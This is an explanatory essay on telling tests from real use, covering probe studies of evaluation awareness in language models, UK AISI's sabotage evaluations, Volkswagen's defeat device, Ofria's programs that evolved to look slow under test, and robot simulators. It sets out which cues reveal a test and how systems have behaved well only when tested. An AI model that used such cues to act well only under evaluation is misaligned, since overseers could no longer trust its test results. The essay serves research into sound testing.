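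The results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. If the distance between the two collections is d, the highest possible AUROC is 1 − (1 − d)²/2, so a score of 0.89 implies that d is at least 0.53.

Some of that distance came from which model wrote the replies, not from testing. Li and colleagues found that this accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores among the real records. Every judging model rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Having another model rewrite up to nine of the final messages did not remove the effect.

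The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. On the same records from coding and office-work tests, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but usually did when asked where the exchange came from. The researchers also could not check whether the models answered honestly.

A classifier for robot logs avoids the last two problems, since engineers train it on labelled data and don't have to ask it anything. But it has a problem similar to that of authorship. Nuro's empty robotaxis have newer hardware and software than its supervised ones, so a classifier could separate the two sets by camera noise or processing delays without detecting that the seat is empty.

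Engineers would need to match the logs by vehicle, software version, route and time of day. They should put all the logs from any one day in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the classifier can score well by memorising that day's weather and traffic. The logs must contain exactly what the driving software received, including timestamps and network delays, but not labels that engineers added afterwards.

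Even careful researchers have no driverless street logs to compare before a car's first driverless trip. Empty-seat runs on a closed course can stand in for them, but a classifier may then detect the track rather than the empty seat.

### Looking for the stage inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations (its internal values) as input. It tests whether the network represents the stage, which a classifier trained on the raw logs cannot show.

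In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They recorded its activations on pairs of short texts that differed in whether the answer affirmed that a test was under way. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired texts to get a direction in activation space, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction.

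The probe chosen by Nguyen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.816 in telling test prompts from real ones on a standard set. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598, and a probe built from bare yes-or-no answers 0.682. The chosen probe also classed 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in three sets of deception tests as test-like, but only 37% in a fourth. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the model internally distinguished tests from real use.

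Later work weakened that interpretation. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, while real users write more loosely, so a probe may be detecting the layout rather than the test. To separate the effects of layout and purpose, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real users' questions as benchmark items and added test questions in a conversational style. Devbunova trained one probe on ordinary benchmarks and ordinary chats, and another on all four combinations of purpose and layout. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

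| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test questions | 0% | 100% |
| Real users' questions | 0% | 0% |
| Real users' questions in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. The other probe did much better, but it may partly have learned to recognise its sources, because all its real prompts came from one collection of chats and all its conversational test questions came from one set of dialogues. Devbunova used a single, fairly small model and does not claim that language models lack a representation of testing.

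Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that probe scores also depend on the wording of the prompts used to build the probe. The experiment combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing real use, and kept the task text identical. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and probe score went from +0.94 to −0.82 when only the wording for real use changed. The model accounted for 0.8% of the variation in the score. A direction that carried no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. According to Noël, averaging over many wordings would help, but adding more test items would not fix the problem.

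Even a sound probe can't establish whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Probes separated tests from real use in all of them, with a best AUROC above 0.7, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of suspicion. The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the response would mention a test.

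Heidari and colleagues then shifted the activations of four of the models in the "test" direction while the models wrote. Mentions of testing became more frequent or more explicit, by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot give, but it covers only what the models wrote about being tested, not whether they behaved any better.

For a car, engineers could replay recorded drives through the driving network and train a probe at each layer, as Wei and colleagues did with the robot arm. A high score would mean little near the cameras, where almost everything in the image is still present, but would be more worrying just before the steering and braking commands. To avoid Devbunova's format problem, engineers would need supervised and unsupervised drives in daylight and darkness, on easy and difficult streets. They could then replay the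 drives on a computer, with no one at risk, while shifting the activations along the probe's direction to check whether the car would have braked at a different moment.

### Letting people try to tell the settings apart

Classifiers and probes examine only existing records. A capable AI system in a real setting could also look for new evidence, for example by checking whether a web search returns plausible results. Developers cannot safely let an untrusted system do this in the real world just to measure how well it does.

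Some AI safety researchers have proposed using trusted people instead. The organisers would build two settings, one closely based on the test and the other with the real tools and access that would make deployment dangerous. Experts, helped by ordinary AI models, would explore a setting and try to work out which one it was. The organisers would also train a classifier on records of these sessions, because language models can pick up statistical traces in text that people miss. If a team at least as capable as the AI system at this task could not tell the settings apart, the system probably couldn't either.

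The argument works at best for systems of roughly human expert ability, and the exercise would be expensive. People also have different strengths from language models. They notice how long a reply takes, which may give them an advantage, but a model might use subtle patterns in the text to decide where to look next. A training classifier applied after the exploration has ended cannot reproduce that use of the patterns.

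The comparison is weaker for robots. A person watching a replay cannot perceive a delay of a few microseconds in a laser return or a faint noise pattern across thousands of camera frames, but a neural network could learn to use either. A human team's failure would be little evidence about d. People would be more useful after a classifier has succeeded, when someone has to work out which feature revealed the stage and whether engineers can remove it.

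### Comparing the same task in both settings

Test and real records often differ because they contain different tasks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem directly. It tests whether Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. Another language model played the human user and made up the results of the tested model's commands. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant.

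They then summarised the tasks in records of their institute's real work with Claude Code and ran the same tasks through the simulation. Because the tasks now matched, any remaining difference should have come mainly from the simulated environment. They showed each of three Claude models one real and one simulated record and asked which was the test. The best of the three, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most scored below chance. GPT-5 was not included.

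The models could not reliably tell the records apart, but this does not prove that the two settings are equivalent. The models saw two records side by side, which is easier than judging one alone, so the formula (1 + d)/2 does not apply to the 62%. The ceiling for such pairs is the same as for AUROC, so 62%, taken at face value, implies that d is at least 0.13. A score below 50% can also reveal a difference, because reversing consistently wrong answers makes them right. The real records all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records it had produced itself, so differences in authorship may have affected the result.

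The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, which the ordinary coding work lacked. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish awareness driven by the environment from awareness driven by the task. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes the first kind as mostly mitigated. Souly and colleagues argue that the second kind does less damage if the same tasks also occur in deployment, because the models would then be suspicious there too.

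UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found that newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, could all reliably distinguish the institute's test scenarios from real use when asked. This comparison was again between unusual tasks and ordinary ones, so it does not show that the newer models could detect the simulation when the tasks matched.

Robot developers can use the same design. They could record a drive through a real junction, rebuild the junction in a simulator with the same traffic and weather, and train a classifier to separate the original sensor data from the reconstruction. Any difference it detected would come from the simulator, not from the choice of scenes. On a closed course, developers could stage the same manoeuvre with real cars. If a language model makes the robot's high-level decisions, they could also ask it AISI's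 question directly, though its answer would not show whether it acts differently when it suspects a test.

### Cues that designers can remove

Measuring d does not show how much of it a designer could eliminate, because that depends on where the cues come from. An incidental cue is a sign of the stage that designers could remove without weakening the guard, such as a test-mode flag in the software, a map file named after the proving ground, or perfectly clean road surfaces in a simulator. An inherent cue follows from the guard itself. If a guard limits a car to 25 miles per hour, the car's speed readings will never go much above 25, and a designer cannot change that without lifting the limit or feeding the car false readings.

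AISI's distinction between environment and task is similar but not identical. A carelessly simulated tool result is an incidental cue. An unusually dangerous task follows from what the tester wants to find out, though mixing it with ordinary work could sometimes make it less conspicuous.

Engineers can find out how much an incidental cue matters by deleting it from the logs and retraining the classifier. Running the old classifier without that input would be misleading, because its score might fall even though other inputs still carried the same information. For example, after the seat signal is removed, the driver's weight may still show in the suspension readings, and a retrained classifier could learn to use those instead.

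## Has a machine ever behaved well only because it was being tested?

Yes, for about seven years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software held pollution down during official tests and let it rise on the road. Engineers designed the software to do this. In an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, self-copying programs came to act differently under test, although nobody had designed them to. In both cases the testers responded by making the test more like ordinary operation.

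### How the cars recognised a test

Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust almost entirely in the laboratory, on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a fixed speed profile. The main American profile lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles with frequent stops. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues) points out that because the procedure is standard and public, anyone can repeat the test fairly, but manufacturers also know in advance exactly what it looks like.

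On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the Clean Air Act. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the agency's description of a software "switch" that used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched the federal test, the engine ran on settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", which met the emissions limits. The rest of the time it ran on a "road calibration", and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The Congressional Research Service said that 11 million vehicles worldwide were reported to carry the software.

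The speed profile was an incidental cue, since regulators could have varied it without spoiling the measurement. The motionless steering wheel was harder to avoid because the car was on rollers. Together, these signals made the laboratory almost perfectly distinguishable from the road, with a distance d close to 1.

Volkswagen had an engineering reason to want two calibrations. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged in a complaint, cited by Contag and colleagues, that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the rules required 120,000. Another device, a catalyst that traps NOx, fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine has to burn extra fuel to clear it. Weaker controls on the road saved fuel and made the filter last longer.

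### Three cars on Californian roads

Researchers made the discovery by measuring the exhaust on the road instead of in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable instruments on five California routes that covered city, highway and hill driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported that one car exceeded the NOx standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both were Volkswagens, and on the rollers in California's own laboratory they had emitted about half and a little over a third of the permitted amount.

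The researchers started every road test with the engine warm, so the higher emissions of a cold engine could not explain the difference. The third car stayed at or below the standard on every route except the hilly one, where it exceeded the standard about tenfold, so the roads were not too demanding for diesels in general.

One of the Volkswagens was also driven nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the standard but fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour. A road test confined to level highway could therefore have missed the problem. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond their three cars, and tailpipe measurements alone could not establish why the two settings gave such different results.

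### What the engine software contained

In 2017 Contag and colleagues published an analysis of the code. They collected firmware images, which are copies of the software in the engine's control computer, from car-tuning enthusiasts and from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops. Many of the images contained pairs of stored curves. One curve gave the maximum distance a car should have covered at each moment since the engine started, and the other gave the minimum. If the car's actual distance stayed between the two, its journey matched an official test cycle.

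Their search tool successfully analysed 924 images and found this code in 406. In 333 of those, at least one test profile was active. The researchers also confirmed that a match changed the exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images. Four images, apparently from December 2014, added a check on the steering wheel's angle. By then California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

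The Fiat 500X used a cruder method. Part of its software cleared the NOx trap under rules meant for official tests, which allowed a clearing to start only in the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started. Contag and colleagues note that this is about as long as a standard test. A timer like this would treat a short trip to the shops the same way as a test, so, like the hypothetical braking rule with the seat signal, it doesn't represent a test.

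The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the control computer, had created both mechanisms and that the carmakers had enabled them. Nobody outside those companies could have learned this from tailpipe measurements, however careful. The search tool, by contrast, took less than two minutes per image on average, because engineers had stored the test profiles in a readable form. A neural network that learned the same dependence would contain no such profiles to find, so examiners would need to use probes and replayed drives instead.

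### Taking the test onto the road

One week after the accusation, Bunker (2015), the head of the EPA's compliance division, told manufacturers in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* to expect tests beyond the standard cycles, in any conditions a driver might reasonably meet in normal use. The agency already had the power to do this. Bunker named no route, speed profile or temperature, so manufacturers had no published procedure to program against. Daly and Krisher (2015), in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*, reported that the extra tests would include road testing.

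After the scandal, German, French and British authorities tested 134 diesel cars, and *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture the NOx emissions of diesel cars in Europe?* compares the results. Apart from a few minor exceedances, all the cars passed the official laboratory test. The authorities then drove them on the road with warm engines, following the laboratory test's speed profile. The 56 cars approved under the older Euro 5 standard averaged 809 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, 4.5 times their limit. The 78 approved under Euro 6 averaged 377 milligrams, 4.7 times theirs.

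This comparison ruled out the most obvious innocent explanation, that real drivers accelerate harder than the official test requires. Manufacturers instead blamed the cold, arguing that engines had to reduce their NOx controls at temperatures like the road tests' average of 10°C. But 16% of the Euro 6 cars stayed below the limit on the road, so the technology evidently could control NOx in those conditions.

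From September 2017, new car models in the European Union had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as a laboratory one. For the road test, a driver takes the car onto ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment attached. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, had been working on the method since 2007, long before the Volkswagen case made it urgent.

The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023) compares 117 cars that its laboratories tested on the road using the new method. About a quarter had gained approval under the old rules. Most of the diesels among them emitted far more than the laboratory limits of 180 or 80 milligrams per kilometre, and some emitted several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road-test limits.

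To allow for measurement error, the rules at first let a diesel car emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. That was still less than half the average for the Euro 6 cars that the three national authorities had tested. The multiplier later fell to 1.43, and in September 2023 to 1.1.

### How much of the improvement came from the road test

Several things changed at once. The European Union replaced its laboratory test cycle on the same day it introduced the road test. A 2018 regulation strengthened checks on cars already in use and required authorities to look for prohibited software. Since 2016, manufacturers have also had to declare any way in which a car weakens its emission controls outside the conditions of the road test (Joint Research Centre, 2023). By then Volkswagen's competitors could also see what its deception was costing it, a total that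 had passed 32 billion euros by 2022 according to Insurance Journal (2022).

Roadside measurements help separate the effect of publicity from the effect of changing the cars. Grange, Farren and colleagues analysed 23,000 readings of Euro 5 diesels in the United Kingdom between 2012 and 2018. After the scandal, NOx emissions from Volkswagen's affected cars shifted in a way that those from other makes and models did not. The researchers attribute the shift to Volkswagen's voluntary fixes. Greater attention from regulators did not make unmodified cars cleaner, which is what one would expect, since their software had not changed.

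The road test probably caused most of the fall in NOx from new models. The replacement laboratory cycle was designed mainly to give more realistic figures for fuel consumption and carbon dioxide, and any laboratory test would still have let cars behave differently on the road. But no country kept the old procedure for half its new models, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall came from the road test and how much from manufacturers' fear of being caught as Volkswagen was.

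### What the new test still missed

The road test is also limited, because it counts only if temperature, altitude and driving style fall within set ranges. A manufacturer could in principle design for those ranges and neglect the rest. *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test* reports NOx emissions from ten diesel cars driven inside and outside those ranges. The seven older cars had a median of 147 milligrams per kilometre on trips that met the test's conditions and 617 in what the researchers called dynamic driving. The three newer cars had medians ranging from 34 milligrams per kilometre on a city route to 318 in dynamic driving.

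Hard driving had become cleaner too, but the newer cars still emitted nine times as much when driven hard as they did in the city. Hard acceleration is difficult for any exhaust system, and these figures cannot show whether the engineers had reached a technical limit or had worked only on the driving conditions the test covered.

Roadside sensors avoid the question of boundaries because they measure the exhaust of whatever drives past. According to ICCT (2025), an international project began using them in 2017 to measure several hundred thousand vehicles each in London and Paris. Researchers disagree about the results for recent diesels. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) uses measurements from across Europe between 2013 and 2023 and concludes that the road test finally brought their NOx emissions into line with requirements. But GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE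 Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* reports that in Edinburgh and Glasgow in October 2021, most diesels approved under the new test still emitted too much. The same readings showed significant improvements and large differences between vehicle families.

Both findings could be correct. An average can fall close to the limit while many cars remain above it, and a sensor on a Scottish street in autumn picks up emissions from cold engines and sharp accelerations, which may be less common on an official test route. The Joint Research Centre has found no evidence of a prohibited device since 2020, so deliberate test recognition is unlikely to explain the remaining excess.

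American results for diesel pickups are less encouraging. ICCT's *Study finds real-world emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States* (2024) used more than 360,000 roadside samples from Virginia and Colorado and found that diesel pickups from four brands emitted on average nearly five times the federal limit. Many of the trucks were built before the EPA's 2015 letter, so the figure is a poor measure of what the unannounced tests achieved.

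A large gap between test and road does not prove that software recognised the test. *Current vehicle emission standards will not mitigate climate change or improve air quality* describes a British government programme that, after the Volkswagen scandal, examined models making up more than half of the diesel cars on the country's roads. The programme found no software tampering except Volkswagen's, yet a large majority of the cars emitted more than twice their limit outside the laboratory. The paper adds that about half of the Euro 6 cars would have met only the Euro 3 limit of 2000. Engineers can produce such a gap by tuning an engine for one narrow test, without giving the software any means of detecting the test. Similarly, if a robot drives worse after moving to a new stage, its developer cannot tell from that alone whether it recognised the earlier test or was only tuned to it.

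### What emissions law forbids

American law deals with this ambiguity by banning defeat devices and defining them by their effect. The definition covers anything that "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions expected in normal driving, with exceptions for starting the engine, emergency vehicles and preventing accidents. A prosecutor therefore need not show that the software identified a test. European carmakers argued that European law was more permissive, but ICCT's *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations* (2016) calls the wording of the two bans nearly identical.

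The Court of Justice of the European Union also took a broad view in July 2022. Volkswagen had installed software that controlled exhaust recirculation according to the outside temperature. The court held that a device that meets the NOx limits only within a certain temperature range is in principle a defeat device, according to Insurance Journal. Volkswagen maintained that the ruling confirmed its software was legal. ICCT (2023) then reviewed tests of European diesels conducted since the scandal and judged that at least 77% showed emissions high enough to suggest a calibration the court's rulings might now prohibit. That is a much larger group than the cars known to have detected a test.

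These bans concern exhaust controls. The same principle applied to driving would prohibit software that makes a car less safe in ordinary service than under test, whether or not anyone intended it. The exceptions would be hard to define. A car should slow down on ice and may properly drive differently in a school zone, so a regulator would have to decide which differences in behaviour the road justifies. A ban limited to deliberate test recognition would be easier to write, but it would not cover software that came to behave differently under test without anyone designing it to.

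### Programs that evolved to pass

Ofria's experiment produced programs that behaved well only because they were being tested. Joel Lehman and colleagues recount it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs. Ofria's small programs copied themselves with occasional random changes, or mutations. A program that performed certain tasks ran faster and so made more copies. To study how populations come to tolerate harmful mutations, Ofria had to stop the programs from getting faster.

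He therefore set up a test. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated environment and measured how quickly it copied itself. The system deleted mutants that copied faster than their parents and returned the rest to the population. Copying rates stayed level for a while, as he expected, and then started to rise.

Ofria eventually found that the isolated environment supplied the same inputs every time. Some mutants happened to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test because they appeared slow, then copied themselves quickly and spread once back in the main population. The programs did not know about the test or aim to pass it. Deleting the mutants that copied quickly during the test left more room for those that copied quickly only outside it.

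His first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main environment. This removed the cue, so no program could act differently under test except by chance. It only reduced the problem, because programs then evolved to perform the speed-enhancing tasks some of the time. A program that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its single test. Those that passed could then run faster in the main population.

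This time the test was misleading because it was too short. Such a program would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts. Selection also makes short road trials less reliable, because a developer who tries many versions of the driving software and keeps the one with the cleanest record will sometimes be choosing the luckiest version.

Ofria's final remedy was to drop the separate test. He tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and, as programs ran, deleted any that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked, and it was safe because a fast program could do no damage before it was deleted. Developers can monitor driverless cars in service in much the same way, but a car may already have hit someone by the time they discover its fault.

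### From selection to driving software

The two cases show that behaving well only under test can result from deliberate design or from selection without any design. Neither involves a driving system, and neither is evidence that today's driverless cars behave this way. Selection needed more than a recognisable test. In Ofria's experiment, the test deleted fast programs while the main environment rewarded them, so a program that was slow in the test and fast in the main environment did better than any consistent competitor.

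A robotaxi developer could create a milder version of that conflict by accident. Suppose it trains the software to avoid every awkward moment on supervised drives, where a safety driver records them, but rewards short journey times when the driver's seat is empty. If the software can also detect whether the seat is occupied, training would favour caution when it is and haste when it isn't. Scoring both kinds of drive by the same standard would remove that incentive, even if the car could still tell them apart.

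## Can a robot tell a simulator from the real world?

A robot could probably tell a simulator from the real world in most cases if training gave it a reason to, as Wei and colleagues' robot arm suggests. Some newer simulators closely predict the results of real robot trials, but a robot can do equally well in two settings that it could easily tell apart. Close predictions therefore don't prove that there is no difference between simulation and the world, although one developer has argued that they do.

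### Where a simulator departs from reality

A conventional simulator begins with a geometric description of a scene. It makes a camera image by tracing light from the sky and street lamps to each surface and then to the lens, usually simplifying the later reflections to save time. The result may have spotless roads and the same brick texture on every wall. For lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, the simulator calculates where a ray in each direction first hits a surface, but a real pulse can be absorbed by black paint, pass through a window or return early from a raindrop. Radar is harder to imitate because its longer waves bounce between metal surfaces and produce echoes that seem to come from empty space.

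Sensors and computers also add imperfections. Every camera chip has a fixed pattern of slightly brighter and darker pixels, which a simulator misses if it only adds fresh random noise to each image. On a real robot, some images arrive late or not at all, whereas a simulator can pause its clock until each calculation finishes. Hardware-in-the-loop testing reduces this difference in timing. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Raquel Urtasun, founder of the self-driving truck company Waabi, said that the time a system takes to process information and respond greatly affects its safety.

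Contact between objects is also hard to simulate. Whether a cup slips depends on friction, on how far a soft fingertip gives, and on a few millimetres of position. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) recorded about 3,500 demonstrations in which people steered a two-armed humanoid robot by remote control, then sent the same commands to a simulated copy of the robot. Small errors in an object's starting position could change the moment of contact and make a successful movement fail, so their program shifted the object slightly and tried again until the movement succeeded or it reached its limit. It eventually reproduced 97.8% of the demonstrations, but because of the retries, this figure overstates how often the first attempt matched. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining differences in friction, flexibility and sensor noise as unavoidable in tasks with much contact.

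Simulated people are also imperfect. A pedestrian replayed from a recording keeps walking even when the car swerves towards her, whereas a real person might jump back. A behavioural model can make her react, but only in ways that its designers or its training data supplied.

After a simulated collision, the simulator puts the car back at the start, often in exactly the same position. The driving software can use this reset as a cue only if it retains information from one run to the next. A fixed starting scene is a cue even without such memory, as the unchanging inputs were in Ofria's experiment, but developers can remove it by varying the scene.

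The choice of situations may reveal more than any of these details. Engineers use simulators to rehearse hazards, while most real drives are uneventful. If 30% of simulated trips contained a near-collision and only 0.1% of real ones did, an observer shown an equal mix of the two could correctly identify about 65% of trips as simulated or real from that difference alone.

Most of these cues, such as unrealistic rain or friction, are incidental. Developers could remove them with better models, and testing would be just as safe because the world would still be simulated. The absence of lasting damage is an inherent cue, because it is what makes the simulator safe. A robot that keeps its records after a simulated head-on collision has evidence that the collision was not real. Developers can clear its memory between runs, but then they cannot test how it behaves over weeks of continuous operation.

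| What the robot receives | Typical difference in a simulator | Kind of cue | Recent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Clean surfaces, simplified light | Incidental | Much smaller |
| Lidar and radar returns | Few lost pulses or false echoes | Incidental | Smaller for lidar, less clear for radar |
| Sensor noise and timing | Noise too regular, delays too short | Incidental | Smaller when the real computers run the software |
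| Contact and friction | Objects slip or stick at the wrong moment | Incidental, but hard to remove | Persists |
| Conduct of people | Weak or stereotyped reactions | Incidental | Unclear |
| Resets | Repeated starts, no lasting damage | Partly inherent | Little change |
| Mix of situations | Far more hazards | Follows from the purpose of the test | Little change |

### Rebuilding a place from recordings

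One way to narrow the sim-to-real gap is to copy a real place. A vehicle drives through it and records camera images, laser returns and its own position. Software separates the fixed background from the moving cars and pedestrians and fits a three-dimensional model to each. It renders these models from the real cameras' positions and adjusts their shapes and colours until the results match the recorded images. Engineers can then delete a van, add a cyclist or move the recording vehicle into the next lane, and render what its sensors would have recorded.

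Waabi automatically builds digital copies of real scenes from its recorded drives, generates lidar returns and camera images from them, and feeds these to its complete driving software. A copy is likely to be most accurate along the path the vehicle drove. If the simulated truck moves two lanes over, the simulator has to fill in the far side of a parked van that no camera saw, and an error there can leave a blurred or warped patch. Reconstructed scenes lack the artificial neatness of hand-built ones, but these flaws can also reveal that a scene is simulated.

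For their humanoid robot, Wang and colleagues scanned the real cups and plates, then matched the camera positions and joint limits. They calibrated only the factors that determine how the robot acts, rather than trying to build a "perfectly photorealistic digital twin". That is sensible for predicting success rates, but it leaves differences between the simulator and the real world that the present control program ignores and a later one might use to tell them apart.

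### Generating the world as video

A learned video simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on many hours of robot video and the commands the robot was carrying out. Engineers don't have to build its geometry by hand or specify physical properties such as the stiffness of a towel. A test starts from a real image of a scene. The robot's control program receives the image and outputs a command, the world model generates the next few frames, and the control program bases its next command on those frames.

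Small errors accumulate because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, reduced this problem by training their world model partly on its own slightly faulty predictions, so it learned to produce a clean frame from an imperfect history. Training only on these predictions can weaken the connection between a command and the movement that follows, so they also included training steps that used real frames.

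*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far generated video drifts from the real recording over 40 seconds. The worst model's results imply a typical pixel error of about 20% of the full brightness range in the first eight seconds and 45% in the last eight. For a model with an added memory of the first frame and recent events, the error rose from about 10% to 13%.

A realistic video can have a large pixel error if it shows a different outcome, so Ma and colleagues also used the Fréchet inception distance. This measure compares the overall statistics of visual features in two collections of images and is zero when they match. For the model with memory, it rose from 41 to 122 over the 40 seconds, which means the generated images as a group became less like real ones as the simulation ran. Small samples inflate the measure, so the increase is more informative than the level.

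Filtering the training data can create another cue. Ma and colleagues discarded videos with severe blur, heavy sensor noise, missing robot data or unsynchronised cameras. Discarding them probably helps the network learn how objects move, but the network's output may then lack faults that real robots encounter, and a classifier could detect their absence.

### Varying the simulator

With domain randomisation, engineers vary the simulator instead of trying to match reality exactly. They set a wide range for properties such as friction, weight, lighting, camera position and delay, and draw new values at the start of every run. A robot that learns to cope with the whole range may handle the real world as one more variant. OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, with a control program that had learned only in simulation.

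Randomisation makes a robot more robust, but does not make reality hard to recognise. Suppose a simulator draws from 100 equally likely variants that an observer can tell apart, and one of them matches reality exactly. An observer who answers "real" whenever that variant appears is always right about the real world and wrong about only 1% of simulated runs. With equal numbers of real and simulated runs, the observer is right 99.5% of the time. The distance d is 0.99. For d to be close to zero, the real world would have to vary in the same way as the simulator, with each kind of lighting or friction equally common in both.

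The observer in this example knows which variant is the real one. A control program trained only in simulation has no examples of reality, so nothing in its training identifies that variant as real. This changes once developers add real recordings to the training data, as Wei and colleagues did. A network with memory may also learn to estimate the friction from its first few movements, because the estimate helps it control the hand. Randomisation would then train the robot to identify this aspect of its surroundings.

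### How well simulated results predict real ones

Wang and colleagues compared six control programs on seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and standing a fallen cup upright. They ran each program 20 times per task on the real robot and 200 times in the matched simulator. The real and simulated success rates differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and by 7 points at most, and the six programs had the same overall ranking in both.

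Twenty trials is a small sample, however, and a program with a true success rate of 50% can easily score 20 points too high or too low. Even if each of the three strongest programs had the same true success rate in simulation and in reality, chance would separate its two scores by about nine points on average. The reported gap is 2.5 points, which could be partly because the trials were more alike than independent trials would be. The experiment is better evidence that the programs rank the same in both settings than that their true success rates differ by only two points.

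Wang and colleagues also used two versions of each program in the comparison, one trained on real recordings and the other on simulated ones, because a program moved directly from the real robot to the simulator might have behaved unstably. They say that their results do not establish equivalent behaviour. To use safety evidence from one stage in the next, a developer needs to know how the same software behaves in both, which this design cannot show.

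In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) ran OpenVLA, a publicly available control program, both in an early version of the system they later called WorldGym and in LIBERO, a hand-built simulator. They used the LIBERO success rates as the reference, so the comparison shows how well one simulator imitates another. The language model GPT-4o judged from the generated video whether each attempt succeeded. For the last three rows of the table, they added random noise to OpenVLA's commands.

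| Test | Success in LIBERO | Estimated success in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| Object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| Goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| Long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| All tasks, slight noise | 9% | 50% |
| All tasks, moderate noise | 6% | 28% |
| All tasks, heavy noise | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the order is correct within the first four rows and within the last three. It is less reliable between the two groups. Without noise, OpenVLA averaged about 67% in LIBERO but 42% in the video model, which scored the slightly noisy program higher. Sampling error could explain that reversal, but not the jump from 9% to 50%. Overestimating performance is the more dangerous kind of error for a robot that could hurt people, because it makes clumsy behaviour look acceptable. The generated videos also contained visible mistakes, including an orange that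 disappeared when the robot handled it.

Jeon and colleagues compared their world model with real trials of eight control programs from RoboArena, a benchmark that several laboratories run on real robots. They started each simulated attempt from the first images of a real one, and GPT-4o graded 4,186 generated attempts from 0 to 5. The programs' average scores correlated with the real leaderboard at 0.989, and their ranks at 0.970.

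A correlation is unaffected by a constant offset or a change of scale, so it would be perfect even if every simulated score were half the real one. Jeon and colleagues also used an image editor to turn real starting images into 746 scenes in places such as mine tunnels and spacecraft. Scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard. They suggest that developers could use the method to assess robots for places where real trials are impractical, but nobody had tested these robots in a mine or a spacecraft. The result shows that a ranking can stay much the same despite a change of scene that any observer would notice.

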